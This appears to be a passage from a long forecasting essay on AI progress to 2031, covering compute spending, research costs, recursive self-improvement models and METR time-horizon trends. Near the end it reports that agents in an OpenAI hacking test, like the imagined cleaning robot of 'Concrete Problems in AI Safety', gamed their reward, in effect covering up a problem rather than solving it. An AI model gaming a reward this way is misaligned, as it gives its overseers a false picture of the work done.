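New methods have often taken little compute to discover, so the next one could still come from a small team. Seven of the 36 innovations Barnett studied came from universities, and six of those took less than 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s could now do in about four days. Someone who watches only the largest companies could easily miss such an experiment, or see it and not think it important. In 2017, anyone judging by compute would have paid far more attention to AlphaGo Zero than to the transformer.

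But proving a method's worth has taken a lot of compute. Convolutional networks and the transformer each needed about 8,000 times more compute to get from a convincing result to frontier scale. A new method that needed a similar scale-up would pass through several larger versions, each with results its developers could study. Existing data centres could shorten the process to a year or two, which would still give the company paying for it a good deal of warning. The public might get less warning. OpenAI published a paper on each of the first three GPT models, but it has never disclosed how much compute o1 took.

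Byrnes's brain-like algorithm would avoid this climb if it needed only a gaming graphics card, but none of the three methods reached the frontier that cheaply. Reasoning came closest because developers could add it to large models they already had, and it spread across the industry in less than a year. Between now and 2031, another cheap addition like that seems more likely to surprise people than a complete replacement for the transformer. It could change how a system behaves even if most of the system's training stayed familiar.

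## How dependence on compute shapes the next few years

The cost of testing a method at full scale affects how fast AI changes through 2031, which ideas researchers test, and who owns the results. This cost would be less of a constraint if AI systems took over much of the research and needed fewer experiments than people do to make progress.

### How fast compute can grow

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft pay for much of the world's new computing capacity. Quartz (2026) puts their combined capital spending at $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that they spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, Bank of America forecasts that the largest data-centre owners will spend up to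 $1,163 billion in 2027. If that forecast covers the same four companies, their spending would grow by at most about 60% in 2027, compared with 84% in 2025 and about 77% in 2026.

These companies are starting to spend more than they earn. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after running costs and investment in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they were $45.2 billion short. They can borrow the difference, and together with Microsoft and Oracle they sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. But further growth will increasingly depend on what investors expect AI to earn.

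Besides money, late deliveries, power and local opposition limit how much compute firms can add. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because other firms were late in delivering capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November, at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by xAI's Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Abilene site at 824. Each of these capacities exceeds the city of San Diego's average use of about 800 megawatts. Local opposition stops some projects. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

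The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI also found that the record for the most powerful site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. Even with construction this fast, companies will have to begin most of the large sites they want for late 2028 within the next year or so, which makes compute easier to forecast than almost anything else about AI.

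Longer training runs, one source of growth in training compute, may stop contributing around 2027. Developers have made their largest runs about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects them to reach the useful limit of about nine months around then. If training compute has been growing fivefold a year, losing this factor would slow growth to about 3.6-fold a year, unless companies added chips faster to compensate.

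The leading developers have also been growing faster than the industry that supplies them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled. OpenAI and Anthropic could outgrow the industry because they used only 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. But if their combined share started at 20% and grew by a third each year, it would reach 40% after about two and a half years and more than 80% after five, and they couldn't keep outgrowing the industry for long after that.

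From then on, fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its spending every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $8 trillion in 2030, or about 8% of what the world produces today. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had already begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

Even if the largest training runs grew only threefold a year, they would be about 240 times larger after five years. By comparison, GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. The limit on growth therefore does much more to keep the way developers build AI the same than to keep the systems' abilities the same, because any new method will have to use chips and buildings that companies have already ordered.

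### Most research compute goes on experiments

The limit affects research as well as model size. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on the training runs that produced their released models with their total spending on research and development compute.

| Company | Compute spending on research and development | Share for final training runs |
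| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $5 billion (2024) | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million (late 2024 to late 2025) | 22.6% |

The rest went to tests at various sizes, artificial training data, and models that the companies never released. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run does, because jobs fail and chips stand idle between tests. They therefore account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending shown in the table. But a company that wants to test more ideas still has to pay for the chips' idle time.

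AI companies also need chips to serve customers, so a popular product brings in money for research but leaves fewer chips for experiments. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much capacity to meet demand.

### Which ideas get a full test

Denain and Wu estimate the cost of a run by dividing its operations by the number a chip actually completes in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rent. The figures below assume a chip that has a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, runs at a quarter of that speed and rents for $2 an hour. The last two values are within Denain and Wu's ranges.

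| Compute (FLOP) | Comparable to | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 10¹⁹ | Every model in the 2017 transformer paper | $90 |
| 10²² | A notable language model of 2023 | $22,000 |
| 10²⁴ | The median innovation in 2028, if Barnett's trend continues | $2.2 million |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 | $1.1 billion |

With $5 billion, a company could pay for more than 2,000 tests of the third size but only four of the largest. Almost anyone can afford a first test of a strange idea, and many ideas can get a second, but someone then has to choose the few that deserve a large test.

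When companies choose which ideas to test, they tend to favour those that fit the software and chips they already have. Suppose two ideas are equally promising and each needs a $2.2 million test. One runs on existing software. The other needs ten engineers, at $500,000 a year each, to spend six months writing new software first. Testing the second idea costs $4.7 million, more than twice as much, and takes six months longer. If it also runs badly on the available chips, a problem Sara Hooker describes in "The Hardware Lottery", the difference is even larger. A sensible manager could reject the second idea every time without believing it was worse.

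Some indirect evidence suggests that research has narrowed in this way. More than half of the world's AI compute was probably outside the five best-supplied laboratories at the end of 2025, in uses such as video recommendation, image generation and biology. Although these uses differ widely, companies rely on much the same design for them. Epoch AI points out that the transformer improved models in many of these fields too, and that the programs that choose posts for Instagram are large transformers.

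Investors are paying several companies to look for other approaches, which is a reason to doubt that research has narrowed very far. The $3 billion that Ilya Sutskever's company has raised would cover well over 1,000 tests of 10²⁴ FLOP each. A better measure of how far research has narrowed would be a record of which methods researchers propose and which ones laboratories agree to test.

Research might also change direction if compute stopped growing so quickly. Cunningham and colleagues discuss the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the most valuable recent methods save much more compute at large scale than at small scale. Good methods may just need scale. Or researchers may have found methods of this kind because they expected compute to keep growing and had little reason to look for ones that would work well with a fixed amount. If the second explanation is right, a company whose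 supply of chips levelled off in 2029 would have good reason to start looking for different methods.

While compute grows quickly, its cost leads researchers to test variations on the transformer first, which makes the near future more like the present. A slowdown in that growth would weaken this effect, but it would probably come too late in the decade for a new method to reach full scale by 2031, unless companies had already developed one in small experiments.

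### Who can afford the tests

Epoch AI gives tentative estimates of how much compute the leading developers used at the end of 2025, counted in H100 chips.

| Developer | Compute, in H100s |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | Probably more than 1 million |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Perhaps slightly under half of Google's 4 million |
| Meta's AI laboratory | Probably less than OpenAI |
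| Whole world, in operation | 12 million to 16 million |

OpenAI had only about 100,000 two years earlier. It has since committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

A university department can afford eight H100s, and judging by Barnett's evidence, that is enough to keep inventing methods. But testing how a new design compares with the transformer at 10²⁴ FLOP would take about ten years on eight chips running at 40% of top speed. OpenAI had more than 200,000 times as many chips at the end of 2025. In practice, a company has to run the test, and it may keep the result to itself.

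Smaller companies could close part of the gap by copying what works. If copying were easy, they would need few experiments and could spend most of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% share for final runs fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused the company of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and both Chinese companies still spent far more on other research compute than on final runs. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. A follower that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need months to train its own model, while the rival kept improving.

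A company with a successful product can reach the frontier without owning data centers, as long as its competitors will rent to it. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute but rents much of it to others, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of what they use. Anthropic has agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to use Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2.

Dependence on compute keeps the near future like the present most of all in who owns AI. The order of the leading companies may well change by 2031, but transformative AI will very probably come from one of them, or from a company that they or their investors supply with chips. The exception would be a method that needed far less compute, such as the brain-like algorithm Steven Byrnes expects.

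### Can research labour replace compute?

All of this assumes that research will keep needing compute in roughly its present proportions. If AI systems could do the work of a million researchers, they might get more from each experiment by designing it better, or by working out in advance which ideas would fail. Economists measure how easily compute and labour can replace each other with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute.

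With equal weights on compute (K) and labour (L), research output is:

F = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1 this becomes the square root of K × L, and at σ = 0 it becomes the smaller of K and L. Suppose compute (K) and labour (L) both start at 1 and only labour grows.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
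| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

With an elasticity of 2, ten times the labour multiplies output by (½ × 1 + ½ × √10)², or about 4.3. With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double output. Whether the elasticity is above or below 1 therefore makes a modest difference to a company that hires ten times as many people, but an enormous difference to one that can run a thousand AI researchers for each person it used to employ.

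Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute between compute and staff. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used for training. They examined how each company's ratio of compute to staff changed as the relative price of the two changed.

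Their first model measures research compute in computing operations and estimates an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, so labour can easily replace compute. Their second measures research compute by the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and the estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

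An invented example shows how the same history can support both results. Suppose wages double, computation becomes ten times cheaper, and the largest models take 1,000 times as much compute. Companies respond by spending a growing share of their research budget on compute. If we measure compute in operations, it has become cheaper and companies have shifted spending towards it, as they would if it could replace researchers. But a full-size experiment now costs 100 times as much, so if we measure compute in experiments, companies are spending a growing share on something much more expensive, which suggests that they can't do without it.

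The data can't settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The proportion is also doubtful, since final runs accounted for less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. An error in the proportion wouldn't matter if the true proportion had stayed the same for ten years, but nobody knows whether it did.

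Other evidence is also divided. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, which supports the second model, while Barnett's finding that many innovations needed little compute supports the first. The answer may depend on the kind of idea, with labour replacing compute well in finding a faster way to do a calculation but badly in finding a new architecture.

In Whitfill and Wu's second model, AI researchers might still get round the limit. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably shows what would happen at full size, a company can run 1,000 useful experiments with the compute needed for one full-size experiment. People have had some success predicting large results from small ones with scaling laws. An AI that was much better at this would in effect multiply the company's experiments, even if labour could never replace them.

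### How much AI speeds up AI research

There are now several measures of how much AI contributes to AI research, but nearly all come from companies that sell the models or from workers judging their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues collect most of the measures below.

| Measure | Result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical workers' estimates of their own gain | 1.4- to 2-fold | METR survey, May 2026, self-reported |
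| Anthropic staff's estimates of their gain from Claude Mythos Preview | About 4-fold | Anthropic, self-reported |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | Up about 8-fold from 2024 to mid-2026 | Anthropic, self-reported |
| Research decisions on which Claude did better than people | 64% in April 2026, against 50% for 2025 models | Anthropic, self-reported |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding models internally | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI, self-reported |
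| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, against under 1% in February | Anthropic, self-reported |

For the last measure, Anthropic divided its work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it (Tadepalli, 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and the company published only the totals. People still supervised the work that Claude led.

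None of these figures measures the speed of research itself. Suppose a project takes 40 days of coding and 60 days of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the project takes 65 days instead of 100, so research speeds up about 1.5-fold. Further improvements in coding could never raise that above 1.7-fold. This is one reason METR's estimate that AI speeds up research inside Anthropic 1.9-fold is compatible with much larger claims about code.

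### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Better AI can help find better methods, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would make progress accelerate with no growth in compute or human staff. The loop's strength is the product of three numbers, and it has to exceed 1:

- How much a 1% increase in research effort eventually improves methods. They put this at about 1, because methods and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year.
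- How much more research effort one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index provides. There is almost no direct evidence on this.
- How many points better methods add. Multiplying compute by about 2.7 has raised the index by about 6.5 points, and they assume that an equal improvement in methods does the same.

The second number therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point. The estimate of the actual figure starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If Anthropic's staff are right that Claude now makes them four times as productive, the gain has been about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4.

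Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Even if it is accurate, the loop is well short of the threshold, because averaging 15% per point over those 16 points would have taken a roughly tenfold gain. They also expect the return per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The return on the latest point could therefore be much higher than the 16-point average, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

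The third number depends on the assumption that better methods are worth as much as more compute at any scale. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative, in which capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and method quality. If both start at 100, capability is 10,000, and raising method quality to 1,000 adds nothing until compute grows too. Automated researchers could then discover excellent methods that nobody had enough compute to use.

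Feedback might also be stronger for some kinds of progress than for others. AI should help most where results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and least with new architectures, which need large tests. But easily checked work has limits too. If a calculation already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can make it at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect spurts of progress that may run out. They also think acceleration is more likely at first in software and mathematics than in messier work, which would make the AI of 2031 even more uneven than today's.

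### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli's October 2026 model separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it does per unit of compute. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 10,000 AI researchers. If AI learns to do twice as many kinds of task, the same 10,000 have to cover twice as much work. If each AI researcher needs a tenth as much compute, the company can run 100,000 of them, but they still have to wait for people to do the tasks AI can't. A self-sustaining acceleration needs both capability and efficiency to improve quickly.

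For both capability and efficiency, Tadepalli divides the rate of improvement by the growth of research effort, and also adjusts capability for how well tasks can replace one another. Both results have to exceed 1. The central estimate for capability is 3.45, because METR's time horizons have been doubling quickly and each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. For efficiency it is only 1.07. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both results exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

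The rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs together. Tadepalli's preferred source, based on the falling price of reaching a fixed test score, puts it at about 3.2-fold a year. The lowest source, which counts only pretraining gains that don't depend on scale, puts it at about 9% a year. Used alone, the first would give an efficiency result of about 1.4, and the second about 0.1. The low figure is less direct because it measures training instead of the cost of running an AI system. But the model holds compute fixed, so gains that appear only at larger scale would help little.

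Tadepalli also leaves experimental compute out of the model, so the 49% figure does not reflect the limit in Whitfill and Wu's second model. Including that limit could only make an acceleration harder.

On this evidence, AI already speeds up research somewhat, but nobody has shown that it can keep research accelerating without more chips. That weakens the idea that ten years of change could soon happen in two, at least for changes that need large experiments. The objection is weaker for changes that researchers can test with little compute on an existing model, such as a new way of training it to reason.

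### What would show the limit loosening

Companies could learn a good deal about how much compute limits their progress without revealing any methods. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, using AI labour as a cheaper substitute for people. They also propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would help nearly as much as doubling both, compute would not be much of a limit.

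Several other signs would be informative:

- AI systems predict the results of large training runs from small ones much more accurately than people do.
- A company spends a falling share of its research budget on experiments, yet its methods improve as fast as before. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in running coding models doesn't show this, because the company may have increased its experiments as well.
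- Methods discovered by AI save as much compute in small models as in large ones, so that their value doesn't depend on more chips.
- Capabilities keep rising at the same rate after the growth of compute slows.

The last would be the most convincing, because it wouldn't depend on what companies chose to report. If OpenAI and Anthropic can no longer grow faster than the rest of the industry, the test could come before 2031. Until then, compute and AI's contribution to research are growing together, so it's hard to tell how much of the progress either would have produced alone.

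## What trends and past forecasts got right and wrong

Most forecasts of AI start by plotting a measure of AI against time and extending its steady rise to a later year. Over a year or two, these extrapolations have predicted fairly well how capable AI will be. They don't indicate what kind of system will have those capabilities, and attempts to forecast that directly have a mixed record.

### What a trend line assumes

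Forecasters who extrapolate a trend assume that the measure will keep its meaning and that whatever has been driving the trend will continue at about the same pace. They can do this without knowing what the driver is, but then the trend gives them no way to tell when the driver is about to change.

A trend line also covers only the ability it measures. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of someone looking at speech-recognition scores in 2013, who might have estimated the scores for 2015 but couldn't have known that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. A single test also tends to give only a short trend to extend to 2031, because, as Sarma and colleagues note, AI systems often reach the top of a leading benchmark within two years of its release.

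Karnofsky considered plotting how impressive AI systems are, but he couldn't find a definition experts would agree on. He had often seen one researcher call a result huge and another call it minor. He preferred to project trends in something measurable, such as the size and cost of models, and to argue separately about what would happen at a given level. He compared this to heating water, where a thermometer shows that the water is nearing a boil long before bubbles appear. But the thermometer is useful for this only because the boiling point is known, and nobody knows the equivalent for AI.

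He also imagined AI that could first do anything a person can do in one second, then in ten seconds, and so on. He thought forecasting from this progression would be confusing. METR later based one of the best-known charts in AI on a similar progression.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins by timing skilled people on software and research tasks, which in its original set took them between one second and 16 hours. It then runs a model about eight times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. One way to write such a curve is:

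p = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^b]

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, then p is one half.

The choice of a 50% success rate greatly affects the measured time horizon. In August 2025, the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's figures for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points give a value of about 0.8 for b, and the same curve then gives rough values for higher success rates.

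| Success rate | Task length for GPT-5 | Extra wait for a 2 hour 17 minute task, if horizons double every four months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | None |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 10 months |
| 95% | About 4 minutes | 21 months |
| 99% | About 30 seconds | 33 months |

The last two rows extrapolate the curve well beyond the two points used to draw it, so they are only a rough guide. But they show why Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a chart of 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. An employer who can check the work and discard half of it might use a model almost three years before an employer who needs it to be right 99 times in 100.

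Using the higher 80% standard mostly lowers the line on METR's graph without changing its slope. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticizes the whole exercise but acknowledges that models have improved at a similar rate by this measure.

### One more year on the line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January, METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks and estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. Several later estimates are close to four months.

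These rates look similar on a chart, but projections based on them soon diverge. METR estimated in spring 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The table starts from 16 hours and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Horizon after one year | Time to reach a working year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 207 days, close to the long-run rate | 1.8 | 54 hours | 4.0 years |
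| Four months | 3 | 128 hours | 2.3 years |
| 89 days | 4.1 | 275 hours | 1.7 years |

All three trend lines reach tasks that would take a person a working year before the end of 2031, but that doesn't mean transformative AI would arrive then. The tasks are mostly software tasks, and a 50% chance of finishing one falls far short of automating a profession.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that METR's November update estimated that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. This allows a rough check of the table. OpenAI released Astra about five months after METR's estimate for Mythos Preview, and over five months the table's three rates predict horizons of about 27, 38 and 52 hours. A 40-hour week closely matches the 38 hours predicted by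 the four-month doubling time.

The fit may be partly luck. METR treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it had in the spring, because locating a model's horizon requires both tasks the model usually completes and tasks it usually fails. As models complete even the longest tasks, almost none are left that they usually fail. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, for which METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, or about 15 months of progress at a four-month doubling. Uncertainty about the current horizon can therefore exceed the growth the trend predicts for the coming year.

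### Benchmark tasks and real work

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones for the November update, including some that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR's earlier tasks all had answers that a program could score, so the rising line on its time horizon plot didn't show this weakness.

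Witkin lists other differences between METR's tasks and ordinary jobs. The tasks don't involve working or competing with other agents, they seldom require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. A model could therefore have a time horizon of several days and still struggle with real office work that takes a person an afternoon.

Companies have begun to publish figures on how AI performs on real work. From these, Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI one. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert who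 already knows the codebase may work up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave the METR-based estimates three to four times too long.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the usual projections imply. But the company's results on harder tasks suggest faster growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 23% of the company's two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour tasks by October. The length of task that agents could complete at these low success rates therefore more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend.

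Both observations could be right if agents are improving at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on short ones. Staff may also have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, a caveat from OpenAI reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to customers. Specialists at OpenAI said that most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came from people. A single horizon doesn't show these differences, which anyone planning around a future system would need to know about.

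### Did reasoning models continue the old line?

Scott Alexander expects new methods to take over where old ones stall and to improve at about the same rate. If he is right, forecasters can extend a line without worrying about what comes next. The arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 is the best recent test of this, because the Epoch Capabilities Index covers the years on both sides of it. These are some of the scores Epoch AI gives:

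| Model | Release | Reasoning model? | ECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | Yes | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 142.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | No | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Yes | 139.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 137.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 150.0 |
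| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Yes | 162.5 |

Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90%. Extending the earlier rate from Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have predicted a score of 146 for June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 scored over 16 points higher. By Naam's rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so the prediction would have underestimated that horizon by a factor of ten.

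Alexander's description doesn't fit this case very well. The old method hadn't stalled, since models without reasoning kept improving by about 6 points a year. Reasoning models started about 4 points above the best of them and then improved by 14 points a year.

There is strong evidence that the new method caused the initial jump. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further to reason, using about 5% more compute, and R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3. At the rate models without reasoning were improving, that gain would have taken more than a year. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores don't overlap.

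The cause of the steeper slope is harder to establish. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of the data and tested how well each predicted later models. On three of four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), separate straight lines for reasoning and other models predicted best. On the fourth, WeirdML, a single line predicted best, so there was no sign of acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on that setting.

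That pattern supports the idea that reasoning training caused the acceleration, but also suggests the acceleration may be limited to work that a program can check. Epoch AI raises other doubts. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines. Companies also began using more compute to answer questions at about the same time, so nobody can isolate the effect of training. WeirdML has only about a year of earlier data, which makes a change hard to detect. And Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model.

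Even people who knew about the new method had trouble predicting its effect. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls reasonable arguments that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. The horizon's doubling time was about 135 days in 2025, down from about 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, so progress was faster than before but without very large jumps.

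Forecasters have one well-measured example of a change of method, when reasoning training arrived and the rate of progress roughly doubled. The next change might do the same, do nothing, or even slow progress for a while as developers learn to use it. Over three years, a rate of 14 points a year adds up to 42 points, and twice that rate adds up to 84. A forecaster who predicts 42 points is implicitly predicting that nothing as important as reasoning training will arrive in that time.

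Systems that work differently can also get similar scores on the index. GPT-4.5 and o1-mini are only one point apart. GPT-4.5 was a huge model that answered without extended reasoning, and OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens for it at launch. The much smaller o1-mini reasoned at length and cost $3. Someone who correctly forecast that AI would score 137 in early 2025 still wouldn't have known what it would cost or whether it would reason before answering.

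### A line can bend without a new method

Progress at Anthropic may have sped up again since October 2025, this time with no known change of method. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent 11 weeks studying the company and found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

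Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the supporting reasoning from the public version. The acceleration also depends on models the company hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate hadn't changed apart from one step up at Mythos. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the change. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only slightly faster than Epoch AI's 14.

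If METR is right, the rate of progress can change even when the method stays the same. Someone who correctly predicts that developers will still use pretraining and reinforcement learning in 2029 could be badly wrong about what those methods will produce by then.

### The game-playing agents of 2016

Some people have tried to forecast directly what kind of system advanced AI would be. Between about 2016 and 2018, many researchers expected it to develop from agents that learned by playing games. DeepMind's Go programs were the most famous results of the period. In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a platform where it hoped a single agent would learn to use a vast range of games and websites by looking at the screen and operating a keyboard and mouse. This was more a widespread expectation than a dated forecast, so judging its accuracy requires some reconstruction of what people expected.

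The 2016 expectation behind Universe was wrong about the method, but the goal was sound. Within four years, the most general systems came from predicting text, and they could discuss almost any subject without any training on games. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in online forms, updates customer records and scores 72.6% on a test of general computer use. Reaching that point took ten years and a network first trained on an enormous amount of text. Developers then made heavy use of reinforcement learning again, so the 2016 expectation looks better in 2026 than it did in 2021.

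Researchers were also right about some of the behaviour. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described an imaginary cleaning robot that was rewarded for seeing no mess, and so might cover up a mess instead of removing it. Ten years later, the agents in OpenAI's hacking test did something similar. Methods have changed since 2016, but the worry still applies because developers still use training that rewards a score.

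### Kokotajlo's 2021 story

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote it as a year-by-year history of the coming years. In it, companies train huge transformers on text, images and video. Excitement about chatbots grows, though they are erratic. Programmers learn to chain many calls to a model together for more complicated work. By 2024 the largest training run has taken about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In reality, GPT-4o, a leading model of that year, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵.

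He was mostly right about the method, and the chains of calls he described resemble the software now built around AI agents. He predicted that in 2025 AI would match expert players at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, by adding reinforcement learning to a pretrained network. Meta's system, which combined a language model with a planning system, played at the level of strong humans in 2022, three years earlier than he predicted.

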